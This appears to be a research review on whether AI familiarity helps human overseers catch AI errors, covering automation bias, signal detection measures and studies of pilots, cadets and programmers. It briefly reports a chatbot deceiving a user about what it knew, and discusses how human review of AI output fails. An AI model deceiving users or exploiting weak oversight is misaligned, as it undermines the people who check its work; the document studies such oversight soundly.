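# Does Technical Familiarity with AI Make Human Overseers Worse at Catching Its Errors?

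## What does it mean to oversee an AI, and to be familiar with it?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch what an AI system produces and step in when it goes wrong. Much of this work is reviewing outputs and deciding whether to accept them. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code largely on its own, for a function that calculates what each member of a club owes. The written requirements cover approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent returns tidy code, the automatic tests pass, and the programmer approves it. But the code treats refunds as cancellations and ignores them, so a member with a £40 charge and a £40 refund appears to owe £40 when under the requirements they owe nothing.

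Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted this bug in one of the tasks they gave to 36 people with at least basic Python skills. They told participants that the tests covered only basic functionality, so nobody had reason to treat a pass as proof that the code was correct. Many reasonable checks would still miss the bug. Rerunning the example from the instructions might not reveal it, and testing a cancelled charge would not. A reviewer has to test a charge together with an equal refund, or read the code and notice what happens to refunds. It is hard to settle whether the people who know AI best are the most likely to suspect a bug like this, partly because "overseeing" and "knowing AI" each cover several different things.

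### Where people check AI

An overseer, or evaluator, is a person who judges whether an AI's output is correct or acceptable. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognize when action is needed and enough control to take it. Familiarity with AI is relevant to the first requirement.

Some of this checking happens before a model reaches the public. Developers show human raters pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train the model to give the kind they prefer. A rater's mistake does more damage than one bad approval. If raters regularly prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, training pushes the model towards confident wrong answers.

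Agents have made a second kind of checking common, the review of finished work. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 63% of developers said they compared an agent's code with the requirements, which is the check that matters in the refund case. About half found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the volume. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that human approval of AI code has become a rubber stamp and that other agents should do the reviewing, with people stepping in only when an agent flags uncertainty or a change passes a set level of risk. People would still have to judge the riskiest and least certain cases under that plan, so the choice of reviewer would matter at least as much as it does now.

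In medicine and the military a person often has to approve a decision before anyone acts on it. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a tool that marks suspected bleeding on a head scan, while a radiologist or emergency doctor makes the diagnosis. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats over-reliance on AI as a particular danger in national security, where a mistake can kill people.

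Gaube and colleagues list "who is qualified" to oversee an AI among the questions that still need an answer. Their framework allows for both system developers who monitor technical performance and experts in the field who judge individual outputs.

### How oversight goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, as when a doctor signs off a scan report because the software is usually right. It produces two kinds of error. A commission error is following a machine's wrong advice, as when a pathologist correctly estimates the share of tumour cells on a slide, then changes the estimate to match an AI tool's wrong figure. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a radiologist might overlook a bleed on a scan because the software did not mark it.

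The refund bug has elements of both errors. The programmer makes a commission error by accepting the agent's wrong work, and an omission error by missing a fault because no test failed. Older automation usually advised on a situation that the operator could inspect separately, but a coding agent produces the work that needs inspecting, so the two errors are harder to tell apart than they were.

The concept of automation bias began in aviation, where it was more clear-cut. By the 1990s cockpit computers were planning fuel-efficient routes and diagnosing faults, and psychologists wanted to know how this affected pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, put pilots of computerised aircraft through flight scenarios with built-in opportunities for both kinds of error. They described the bias as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking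 and processing". In related work for NASA, Skitka, in *Automation*, put students at a simulated instrument panel with an automated aid and told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges could not. On six of 100 events the aid gave no alert when it should have, and on six more it recommended something that the other instruments contradicted. Many later experiments on oversight also plant known errors and count how many of them people miss.

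People can also err in the other direction, by rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. This is called algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) proposed that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same error. They give the example of a driver who would forgive their own choice of a bad detour, but who stops trusting a satellite navigation system after it makes the same mistake. This shouldn't be treated as the normal human reaction to machines, though, since Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement.

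Aversion to AI can look like vigilance. An overseer who rejects every output will catch every error, but will also reject every correct output. Researchers therefore distinguish the share of errors a person catches from the person's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones.

In all of these failures, the overseer could have found the error by looking properly, but sometimes that isn't possible. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) gives two reasons why human supervision stops working as agents improve. The agent may act faster than anyone can review, or it may work outside the reviewer's expertise. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI on tasks where the human supervisor may know or do less than the AI. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a person who could not have answered it alone judges the arguments. The term's meaning has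 shifted somewhat. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 for the problem of making good use of limited human supervision, and Bowman and colleagues used it in 2022 for supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Supervisors may therefore lack time or knowledge, and familiarity with AI might help with one problem but not the other.

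### What "familiar with AI" can mean

Researchers who ask whether familiarity helps have measured at least four things under that name.

Tested AI knowledge is what a person knows about how AI works, as measured by quiz questions with right answers. Self-rated AI knowledge is how much the person says they know. The two can differ because people who know little about a subject often don't notice how much they are missing. AI use is how often and for how long someone has worked with AI tools, which they can do without learning much about how the tools work. Technical AI background is training or work in building AI systems or analysing data with them. A person with that background will probably do well on the quiz, but may hardly ever have reviewed an AI's output where mistakes had consequences.

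The popular term "AI literacy" covers several of these without distinguishing them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it roughly as the competence to use AI tools effectively and to good purpose. That seems to include some knowledge and some practice, so a study of "AI literacy" could be measuring either.

Task expertise and attitude to AI get confused with familiarity but are not part of it. Task expertise is skill at the work under review, such as programming or reading scans, with or without AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a paper on pathologists, cites an older theory, the theory of technology dominance, which predicts that people with little experience of a task are more likely to rely too heavily on automation. For pathologists, that prediction is about their experience of pathology, and whether it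 holds does not depend on what they know about AI. Attitude to AI is how favourable or sceptical a person is towards the technology, and a person can hold either attitude whether or not they understand how AI works.

These traits tend to occur together, which is the main difficulty in interpreting the evidence. People who build AI systems can usually program, so if AI engineers turn out to be good at catching bugs in AI-written code, they may just be good at catching bugs in any code. People who like AI presumably use it more. A study must measure the traits separately before it can attribute a result to one of them. Dissanayake and colleagues did this by asking about Python skill and experience with AI agents in different questions, though both measures were self-reported.

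Ines, an invented reviewer, has maintained billing software for an insurer for fifteen years and works with a coding agent all day. She says she understands AI very well, but she would fail a quiz on how language models learn and has never built one. She also thinks AI is oversold. A study would class her as familiar with AI if it measured use or self-rated knowledge, but as unfamiliar if it used a quiz or asked about her training in AI. If she catches the refund bug, the reason could be her fifteen years of working with refunds or her low opinion of AI, rather than her daily use of the agent.

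### Why familiarity might help, and why it might hurt

Familiarity with AI could help overseers because nobody can check everything. A reviewer with ten minutes has to choose where to look, and someone who knows how AI tends to fail should choose better. *AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting AI-written code, reports that engineers who work with coding tools for a long time begin to notice code that compiles and passes its tests but keeps running quietly in a damaged state when something fails. Typical signs include errors that the program catches but doesn't report and tests that cover only the case where all goes well. Human programmers do not fail in this way at the same rate, so a reviewer who has only worked with human code may look in the wrong places. Tested knowledge could also help, because a person who understands that a language model can write fluently about things it has got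 wrong has less reason to treat fluency as a sign of accuracy. Proposals to teach AI literacy as a protection against over-reliance depend on something like this being true, although Bengio and colleagues caution that how well such measures work varies a lot with the task and the people.

The opposing argument is equally plausible. People who use a tool a lot have mostly seen it work. One regular user told Dissanayake and colleagues, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Checking less can be reasonable. Suppose a proper check takes ten minutes and always finds any error. Finding one error then takes an average of 50 minutes of checking if the agent is wrong one time in five, and more than eight hours if it is wrong one time in fifty. An experienced user of a good agent has good reason to check less, but any errors in the unchecked work go uncaught.

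Technical knowledge could also make overseers worse at catching errors. Someone who believes they know how these systems work may feel able to judge an output by its general look and skip the tedious work of comparing it with the requirements. This could happen even if their knowledge is real, because knowing how a neural network learns does not tell them whether a particular function subtracts refunds.

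Experience with an AI should include failures as well as successes. If Dietvorst and colleagues are right about how people react to a machine's mistakes, heavy users should end up warier than novices, provided they notice the mistakes. The programmer who approved the refund code remembers it as another time the agent got it right. So the effect of long use may depend a good deal on whether, and how soon, people discover errors in that line of work.

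Both predictions could also be true, but of different kinds of familiarity. Daily use might weaken the habit of checking, while tested knowledge strengthens it. Or both could be true of one kind of familiarity at different levels. Complete beginners may be wary of the machine, people who know a little may trust it too much, and people who know a lot may have learned where it fails. Reliance on the machine would then rise with a little familiarity and fall with more. Researchers have reported this pattern from an experiment in nine countries. If it is correct, a study that fits a straight line could find that familiarity hurts, helps or makes no difference, depending on whether its participants were mostly beginners, mostly experts or a mixture.

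## How do researchers measure whether someone catches an AI's errors?

Overall accuracy can rate a reviewer who catches no errors above one who catches most of them. Suppose a coding agent writes 100 functions and gets 95 right. A reviewer who approves all 100 without reading them makes the right decision 95% of the time. A more careful reviewer who finds four of the five bad functions but also sends back ten good ones is right only 89% of the time.

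Overall accuracy becomes a worse measure of error-catching as AI improves, because a person who approves everything scores higher when there are fewer errors. This also affects any comparison between people who know AI well and people who don't. If the experts in a study are more accurate, they may be better at spotting errors, or they may just approve more of the AI's answers.

Researchers avoid this problem by separately measuring the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that a person flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the person flags. To measure both, they need some outputs that they know are correct and some that they know are wrong. The wrong ones are often seeded errors, which are planted mistakes like the refund bug.

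### Sensitivity and response bias

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using signal detection theory to study oversight. The theory separates how well people can detect something from how readily they report it. They count unfair outputs as errors along with inaccurate ones, but researchers must choose a standard of fairness before they can say which outputs are unfair.

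In this theory, every output gives the reviewer some impression of how likely it is to be wrong. Wrong outputs look worse on average, but there is a lot of overlap, since some errors are well hidden and some correct code looks odd. The reviewer flags anything that looks worse than a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is how far apart the wrong and right outputs look to that person. Response bias, written c, is where the person puts the threshold. The formulas are:

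d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% of it lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. A person with a d′ of 0 flags wrong and right outputs at the same rate, and so can't tell them apart. A positive c means the person leans towards approving outputs, and a negative c means they lean towards flagging them.

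Suppose two reviewers check the same 200 outputs, of which 40 are wrong. Reviewer A flags 60% of the wrong outputs and 20% of the right ones, while Reviewer B flags 40% and 9%. Both have a d′ of 1.09, which is 0.25 − (−0.84) for A and −0.25 − (−1.34) for B.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Someone who approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 40 | 24 | 16 | 0 |
| Correct outputs wrongly flagged, out of 160 | 32 | about 14 | 0 |
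| Right decisions overall | 76% | about 81% | 80% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | about 1.1 | about 1.1 | – |
| Response bias (c) | about 0.3 | about 0.8 | – |

A and B are equally good at telling wrong outputs from right ones, but A flags outputs more readily. A catches 50% more errors than B, yet is less accurate than B and even less accurate than someone who approves everything. A finds eight more errors than B but wrongly flags about 18 more correct outputs, so an employer should prefer A if a missed error does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is surely true when checking head scans for bleeding, but probably not when checking suggested spellings.

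If someone then tells B to be more sceptical and B starts flagging as A does, B's catch rate rises from 40% to 60%. B is no better at recognising errors, but anyone who looked only at catch rates would mistake this for better oversight. If B went on to flag 90% of the wrong outputs with the same d′, the false-alarm rate would reach about 58%, and B would reject about 92 correct outputs to find 36 errors. So when people with a low opinion of AI catch more of its errors, researchers also need to know how many correct outputs they rejected.

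Telling people to be sceptical may not even move the threshold much. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, had 131 people sort 216 images into two categories, first alone and then, in a later session, with advice from a pretend AI. The advice was about 90% accurate at the start and the end, but in the middle its accuracy fell steadily to below 50%. Participants who were told to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI accepted 77% of its advice, and the others accepted 78%. The cautioned group was at most slightly less misled by wrong advice, and it gained less from correct advice.

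Overall, participants accepted 45% of the wrong advice and 86% of the correct advice. If each rejection counts as a flag, their catch rate was 55% and their false-alarm rate was 14%, for a d′ of about 1.2. The invented reviewers are therefore not unrealistically bad.

A high catch rate can also come from stubbornness. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and misleading headlines. When people's own answers differed from the AI's, they kept their correct answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong, but they also rejected the AI's answer 66% of the time if it was right. Those two averages give a d′ of only about 0.4, since people mostly kept their own answer in both cases.

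(Berger and colleagues count the acceptance of correct advice as a success, where the formulas above count the rejection of wrong advice. This makes no difference to d′, but it reverses the sign of c, so anyone comparing response biases across studies has to check which way round the researchers counted.)

High sensitivity isn't enough either. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI systems that oversee other AI systems, illustrates its measures with an overseer that rejects 99% of errors and 58% of correct recommendations. That overseer has a d′ of about 2.1, nearly twice that of A or B, but few people would put up with so many false alarms. The researchers also recorded whether an overseer that rejected an error named the actual fault. The same check is useful for people, because a programmer who sends back the refund function over its variable names has flagged a wrong output without catching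 the bug.

The formulas work badly in small experiments. Both z(0%) and z(100%) are infinite, so d′ can't be calculated for a person who catches every seeded error. The usual remedy, which Peters and Scharlau used, is to add 0.5 to each count. Even then, if there are only four seeded errors, catching the fourth raises a person's d′ by nearly 0.8, which is most of the difference between A and someone who can't tell right outputs from wrong ones. The formulas also require that wrong outputs vary about as much as right ones in how suspicious they look. If some errors are obvious and others almost invisible, a person's d′ can change when only their threshold has changed.

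### A case where accuracy hid the missed errors

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) shows how much overall accuracy can conceal. Building on earlier fact-checking experiments, the researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items. The raters decided, for example, whether a household robot should refuse a task or whether a chatbot's message was deceptive. The researchers took the most common answer among three raters as a "committee" verdict.

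Some raters worked alone. Others chose from up to three answers suggested by Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short reason. Another group had help from Gemini 3 Flash, which split each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about.

Committees were right on 62.5% of items when they worked alone, 61.7% with suggested answers and 64.5% with divided questions, so the help made almost no difference overall. But accuracy was lower with help on the items that the helping model got wrong when it answered by itself. On the items Sonnet got wrong, committее accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% with Sonnet's suggestions. On the items Gemini got wrong, it was 36.2% without help and 21.8% with Gemini's divided questions.

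An example with 1,000 typical items shows how both things can be true. Sonnet gets about 653 of them right and 347 wrong. On the 347, unaided committees are right about 127 times and aided committees about 71 times, a loss of 56 corrections. On the 653, aided committees gain about 48 right answers because they agree with Sonnet more often. The net loss is eight right answers in 1,000, so total accuracy barely reflects the loss of the 56 corrections an overseer is there to supply.

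In one item, a chatbot answered a question about eating disorders as if the user were male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters correctly called this deceptive. Sonnet's suggestions gave a case for each side, and two of the three raters who saw them chose "not deceptive". Assistance also lowered accuracy where mistakes could be dangerous. Unaided committees judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe robot plans correctly, compared with 81.2% for committees given suggested answers and 84.9% for those given divided questions, though accuracy on safe plans went up.

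Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational because they collected the conditions in separate studies and can't establish that they assigned raters at random. The groups may therefore have differed from the start. Weaker raters in the aided groups would not explain the results very well, though, because they should also have done worse on the items the models got right. The aided committees did better on those items, by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini.

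This measure also differs from a true catch rate. Raters answered the questions themselves instead of flagging the model's answers, and "wrong" refers to what the model said when it worked alone, which was not always what raters saw. For the factual questions, the models could search the web when working alone but not when helping. So the figures are good evidence that aided raters shared more of the models' mistakes, but weaker evidence of how often raters followed a particular piece of bad advice.

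Shi and colleagues also nearly got the comparison backwards. On one set of factual questions, the unaided group mistakenly included ratings from before they built their platform, so it had about seven answers per question while the aided groups had about three. A vote among more raters is more accurate, so the unaided raters looked better than they were. On another dataset, the software threw out 25.8% of the unaided answers because of how they were typed, but almost none of the answers from people who divided questions. The researchers corrected both faults before calculating the final results.

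### What other measures can and cannot show

Many researchers measure the accuracy of people's final decisions, which is easier than measuring whether they catch the AI's errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, chosen because each measured in some way whether people relied on AI when they should. Even among these, only 13 reported how often people accepted wrong advice, while 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions. Twenty of the studies used lay people or crowd workers, so they provide little evidence about experts.

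A common substitute for measuring whether people catch an AI's errors is measuring how often they switch to its answer. A person answers a question, sees the AI's answer and may then change their own. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the number of times people switch to the AI's answer, divided by the number of times they initially disagreed with it. This measures how much the AI influences people, but not whether that influence is good. Suppose two people each disagree with an AI 20 times and switch ten times, and the AI is right in ten of the 20 cases. One might switch only when the AI is right, and the other only when it is wrong. Both would have a switch fraction of 50%, but the first would catch all ten errors and the second would catch none.

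Researchers can fix most of this by counting switches to right and wrong answers separately, as *Adjust for Trust* (2025) does. But the count still misses errors where the person makes the same mistake as the AI, because the two never disagree. These are probably the errors that overseers are most likely to let through. The 80% that Berger and colleagues found also leaves them out.

Asking people how much they trust an AI is a less direct way to measure whether they catch its errors, but it can help explain why they check. One participant in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". In that study, the correlation between how far people said they relied on the AI and how often they followed its recommendations, whether or not those were right, was 0.425, so their answers accounted for about 18% of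 the variation in what they did. *Adjust for Trust* cites earlier work in which people's general tendency to trust did not predict their reliance.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found a larger gap between what people thought of an assistant and whether they followed it. In one experiment, people discussed four reasoning questions with an assistant that was either always right or always wrong. The assistant then argued for the wrong answer to a question they had confidently got right. Among people who never learned the correct answers, 38% gave in to the assistant that had always been right and 48% to the one that had always been wrong, but this difference was not reliable. Yet their ratings of how deceptive the assistant was differed with its record. The record affected decisions only when people learned the correct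 answer after each conversation. In that case, 67% gave in to the assistant that had always been right and 21% to the one that had always been wrong. So people who know a lot about AI may say they trust it less without catching more of its errors.

Willingness to use AI is also a poor measure of whether someone catches its errors. One person may use an AI gladly and check every line, while another dislikes it but has to use it for work and has no time to check. Raees and Papangelis make a similar point about people who rely on systems they don't trust. Willingness may predict how often someone has the chance to miss an AI's errors, but not what share they miss.

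Confidence is a more useful measure if researchers compare it with whether the person was right. This comparison shows how well calibrated the person is. A reviewer whose confidence drops when they are wrong at least knows which decisions to pass to someone else. Confidence alone can't distinguish a reviewer who checked the refunds from one who was reassured by tidy code. In the study by Shi and colleagues, raters who worked through Gemini's divided questions were more confident than unaided raters but corrected fewer of Gemini's mistakes.

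## Do people who score higher on AI knowledge follow wrong AI advice less often?

The idea that a little familiarity with AI makes people trust it too much, and that more familiarity corrects this, comes from an experiment about aircraft. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States.

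They expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as background in AI increases, because people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it (the Dunning-Kruger effect). People with the most background should rely on AI about as much as is warranted.

Horowitz and Kahn taught participants to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten real rounds, with parts of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to look. In each, they gave an answer, usually received a recommendation, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser was fully tested or still in training, and whether the advice was right.

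The results had the expected shape. These are the rates at which people changed their answer after AI advice, as predicted by a model that holds traits such as age and education constant:

| | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole AI background index | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge quiz | 22% | 25% | 16% |

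The differences are small, amounting to one extra change of answer per 20 rounds of AI advice between the bottom of the index and the peak.

The index also combines several kinds of familiarity. Two-fifths of it is what Horowitz and Kahn call familiarity, which ranges from never having heard of AI, through following it in the news, to working on it professionally. Another two-fifths is experience, which covers programming and the use of applications such as translation software, counted only if the person realised the application used AI. The remaining fifth is AI knowledge, tested with a quiz. The largest rise, from 19% to 29%, is in familiarity, where people reported their own exposure. On the quiz, the rise is only three percentage points, and most of the change is a fall at the highest scores.

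### How much can the top of the curve bear?

Horowitz and Kahn gave the quiz a low weight because it was so hard. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants got both questions right.

Those 25 people would have accounted for about 110 of the experiment's roughly 40,000 rounds with AI advice. If they changed their answer 16% of the time, the margin of error would run from about 9% to 23%, which includes the rate for people who knew nothing about AI. The top of the quiz curve therefore depends heavily on people with middling scores and on the type of curve Horowitz and Kahn chose to fit.

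That choice matters for the whole index too. Their model is

log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289*b* − 1.547*b*²

where *b* is a person's AI background and the log-odds are a rescaled version of the probability. The constant bundles together everything else in the model. A curve of this type is symmetrical, so if it bends at all, it has to come down in the same way that it went up. It peaks where *b* is 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. But three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so most of them were on the rising part of the curve, and fewer than a quarter provide the evidence for the fall.

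The formula gives the reported 16% only when the score, *b*, is 1. The highest score in the summary statistics is 0.86, where the formula gives about 19%, nearly the same as at the bottom of the scale. So the model is decent evidence that reliance stops rising at some point, but weak evidence that real people with the strongest AI backgrounds rely on AI less than novices do. The unadjusted averages support the theory slightly more, since switching peaked near the average score and was lower above 0.31.

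The quiz is also a doubtful test of knowledge. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) print the two questions they used when they repeated the experiment with military cadets. One asks people to select the correct statements about AI from a list. The other asks what types of AI there are, and the intended answer is presumably "Supervised, Unsupervised and Reinforcement Learning". Strictly speaking, those are types of machine learning, so an expert could reasonably have chosen "None of the above". Neither question tests knowledge of how AI goes wrong, which would help an overseer most.

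The curve doesn't measure error-catching, which is a more serious problem for anyone choosing overseers. Horowitz and Kahn counted how often people changed their answers after any AI advice, and the advice was wrong about half the time. People at the top of the index changed their answers less often than people at the bottom, so switching rates alone can't justify describing the bottom as averse to AI and the top as balanced, as Horowitz and Kahn do.

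The study does offer one piece of evidence that people with more AI background chose better. Among participants who had done badly during practice, it examined rounds where someone switched from a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. About 50% of these switches were improvements at low levels of AI background, as expected by chance, compared with nearly 70% at high levels. This large difference looks like people being better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than just more or less ready to switch. But the analysis leaves out everyone who kept their answer, so it measures the quality of the switches, not the share of wrong advice that people rejected. It also applies only to the weaker performers, and the same shortage of people with a strong AI background affects it.

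Knowing that AI can be wrong would have done little to help most participants catch its errors, because they had trouble judging the aircraft themselves. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, and guessing would have given them 2.5.

### West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with people who knew more about AI and were better at the task. They invited 529 cadets taking a compulsory international relations course at the United States Military Academy at West Point, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier, 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

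They rebuilt the index for both groups. Because 14% of cadets got both quiz questions right, they raised the quiz's weight to one-third of the total, equal to familiarity and experience, and added a science or engineering degree to the experience score.

| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| AI background index | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Knowledge quiz score | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
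| Changed answer after AI advice | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed answer after human advice | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds where the AI was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" right AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

(The paper's summary statistics put overall switching at 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, while its text gives 6.5% and 11.6%. It doesn't explain the discrepancy, but cadets switched a little over half as often on either set of figures.)

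The figures for wrong advice come from the easier rounds, where people could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer. The 8.3% and 18.2% figures are more useful because they count only rounds in which the AI was wrong. By that measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. The gap may understate their resistance to it. There were only two possible answers, so wrong advice could mislead only people whose first answer was right. The cadets did much better in the practice rounds, so they were probably right at first more often and had more chances to be misled.

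AI knowledge does not appear to explain why West Point participants followed wrong advice less often. In the same paper, Kahn and colleagues ran a regression, which estimates how each trait is associated with an outcome while holding the other traits constant, on 870 rounds where the AI was wrong. Being at West Point was associated with a drop of 10.5 percentage points in following the wrong advice. AI background had a coefficient of 0.009, with a standard error of 0.015, which means that people with more AI background followed wrong advice very slightly more often, by an amount well within what chance would produce.

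The background scores appear to be standardised. If so, people with one standard deviation more AI background are estimated to follow wrong advice somewhere between two points less and four points more. A large benefit from AI background is therefore unlikely among people who are otherwise similar. However, the analysis could miss a benefit from knowledge itself. Two-thirds of the index measures familiarity and experience, so if knowledge and use have opposite effects, a combined score could hide both. The regression also fits a straight line, which could miss a curved relationship. And since cadets have higher AI scores, the term for being a cadet may absorb some of the effect of their knowledge. These limitations are not evidence that knowledge protected anyone.

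The responses to human analysts also suggest that AI knowledge was not why cadets changed their answers less often. Their rate was about half the public's whether the adviser was an AI or a person. If knowing about AI had made them wary of it, the gap should have been wider for AI advice. Cadets seem to have been more reluctant to change an answer in general.

That reluctance could have many other explanations. The cadets had military training, including in making decisions under pressure. About 72% of them were men, compared with 43% of the public sample, and more of them had studied science or engineering. They all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. They also did better in the practice rounds, which is perhaps the most obvious explanation, since a person who can see that an aircraft is friendly has little reason to believe an AI that calls it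 hostile. The cadets still have an advantage when the regression controls for practice scores, but five easy rounds are a crude measure of skill.

The surveys were also three years apart. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because the aircraft task had not changed and the average person was probably still at an early stage of learning about AI. The second reason is weaker. Chatbots became ordinary tools for students between 2022 and 2025, and we can't tell from the public's 2022 answers how people the cadets' age would have treated an AI's advice in 2025. Kahn and colleagues credit the cadets' education and training with much of the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

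They also suggest that the cadets are further along the curve from the earlier experiment. Whether this explanation works depends on the version of the curve. On the original weights, the cadets average about 0.39, which is past the peak in the unadjusted averages but close to the peak of the fitted curve, where people should change their answers most.

How often each group rejected correct advice should show whether the cadets were more discerning or only more stubborn, but the reported figures probably don't measure this. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and treat this as algorithm aversion. Since the AI was right in only about half of the rounds, that would mean people rejected nearly 90% of its correct advice. More likely, Kahn and colleagues counted anyone who did not switch as having rejected the advice, including people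 who had already given the right answer. The number of rounds supports this explanation, because it matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, not just those where the person and the AI disagreed. Without a usable rate for the rejection of correct advice, we can't calculate the cadets' sensitivity.

### Programmers and invented column names

A better test would measure AI knowledge separately from skill and attitude, and compare how people treat good and bad advice. In *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?*, Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues (2025) tried to do this with programmers. Their plan went through peer review before they collected any data, which makes it harder to look for a convenient result afterwards. The journal *Business & Information Systems Engineering* accepted the plan in January 2025, according to its *Registered Reports* page.

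The plan, *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, called for at least 550 people in the United States who said they could program. Each would write Python code for three short tasks. After each attempt, they would see code for the same task from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and could revise their own. They would then learn how both versions had done on hidden tests. Half the participants would get good advice every time, while the others would get bad advice on the second task.

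The bad advice was a realistic mistake. In the plan's example, the task is to remove rows with missing entries from a table of job advertisements. Copilot has access to the programmer's code but not the table, so it guesses the most likely column names, and its code refers to columns called Location, Industry and Sector that the table doesn't have. Anyone can catch this by comparing the code with the picture of the table, but a person who knows that the AI had no access to the table has a specific reason to do so. This is about as favourable a case for AI knowledge as one could design, because people who have that knowledge know exactly where to look for the error.

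Participants took an AI literacy test before they started, apparently the 16-item objective test from *Toward an Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (Weber, Pinski and Baum, 2023). The analysis also controlled for programming skill, attitude to AI and trust in it, so this is closer to a test of AI knowledge itself than either of the aircraft experiments.

Leffrang and colleagues found that AI-literate programmers took less of the AI's advice, both good and bad, and that the difference was greatest when the advice was bad. They were probably somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, and also more inclined to reject advice in general. A software vendor's summary, OwnYourAI's *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?*, reports a final sample of 542 and a 3.5% drop in advice-taking for each standard deviation of AI literacy. Those figures are second-hand, but if they are about right, the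 overall effect is small.

Whether this sort of mistrust is useful depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 suggestions and 50 are bad. Suppose also that AI-literate programmers reject an extra 10% of the bad suggestions and an extra 4% of the good ones. They will stop five more errors and throw away 38 more good suggestions. If the assistant is wrong half the time, the same programmers will stop 50 more errors and throw away 20 more good suggestions.

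The measure of advice-taking also has a weakness, because it doesn't show whether a person caught the error. Leffrang and colleagues planned to use three measures of text similarity to score how far a person's final code had moved from their first attempt towards Copilot's version, from 0 for no movement to 1 for complete adoption. A programmer who copied Copilot's code but deleted the three invented columns would have caught the error, yet would score as having taken most of the advice. Another who ignored Copilot and left a different bug in place would score as having resisted it. The planned check on whether the final code worked would be more useful to an employer.

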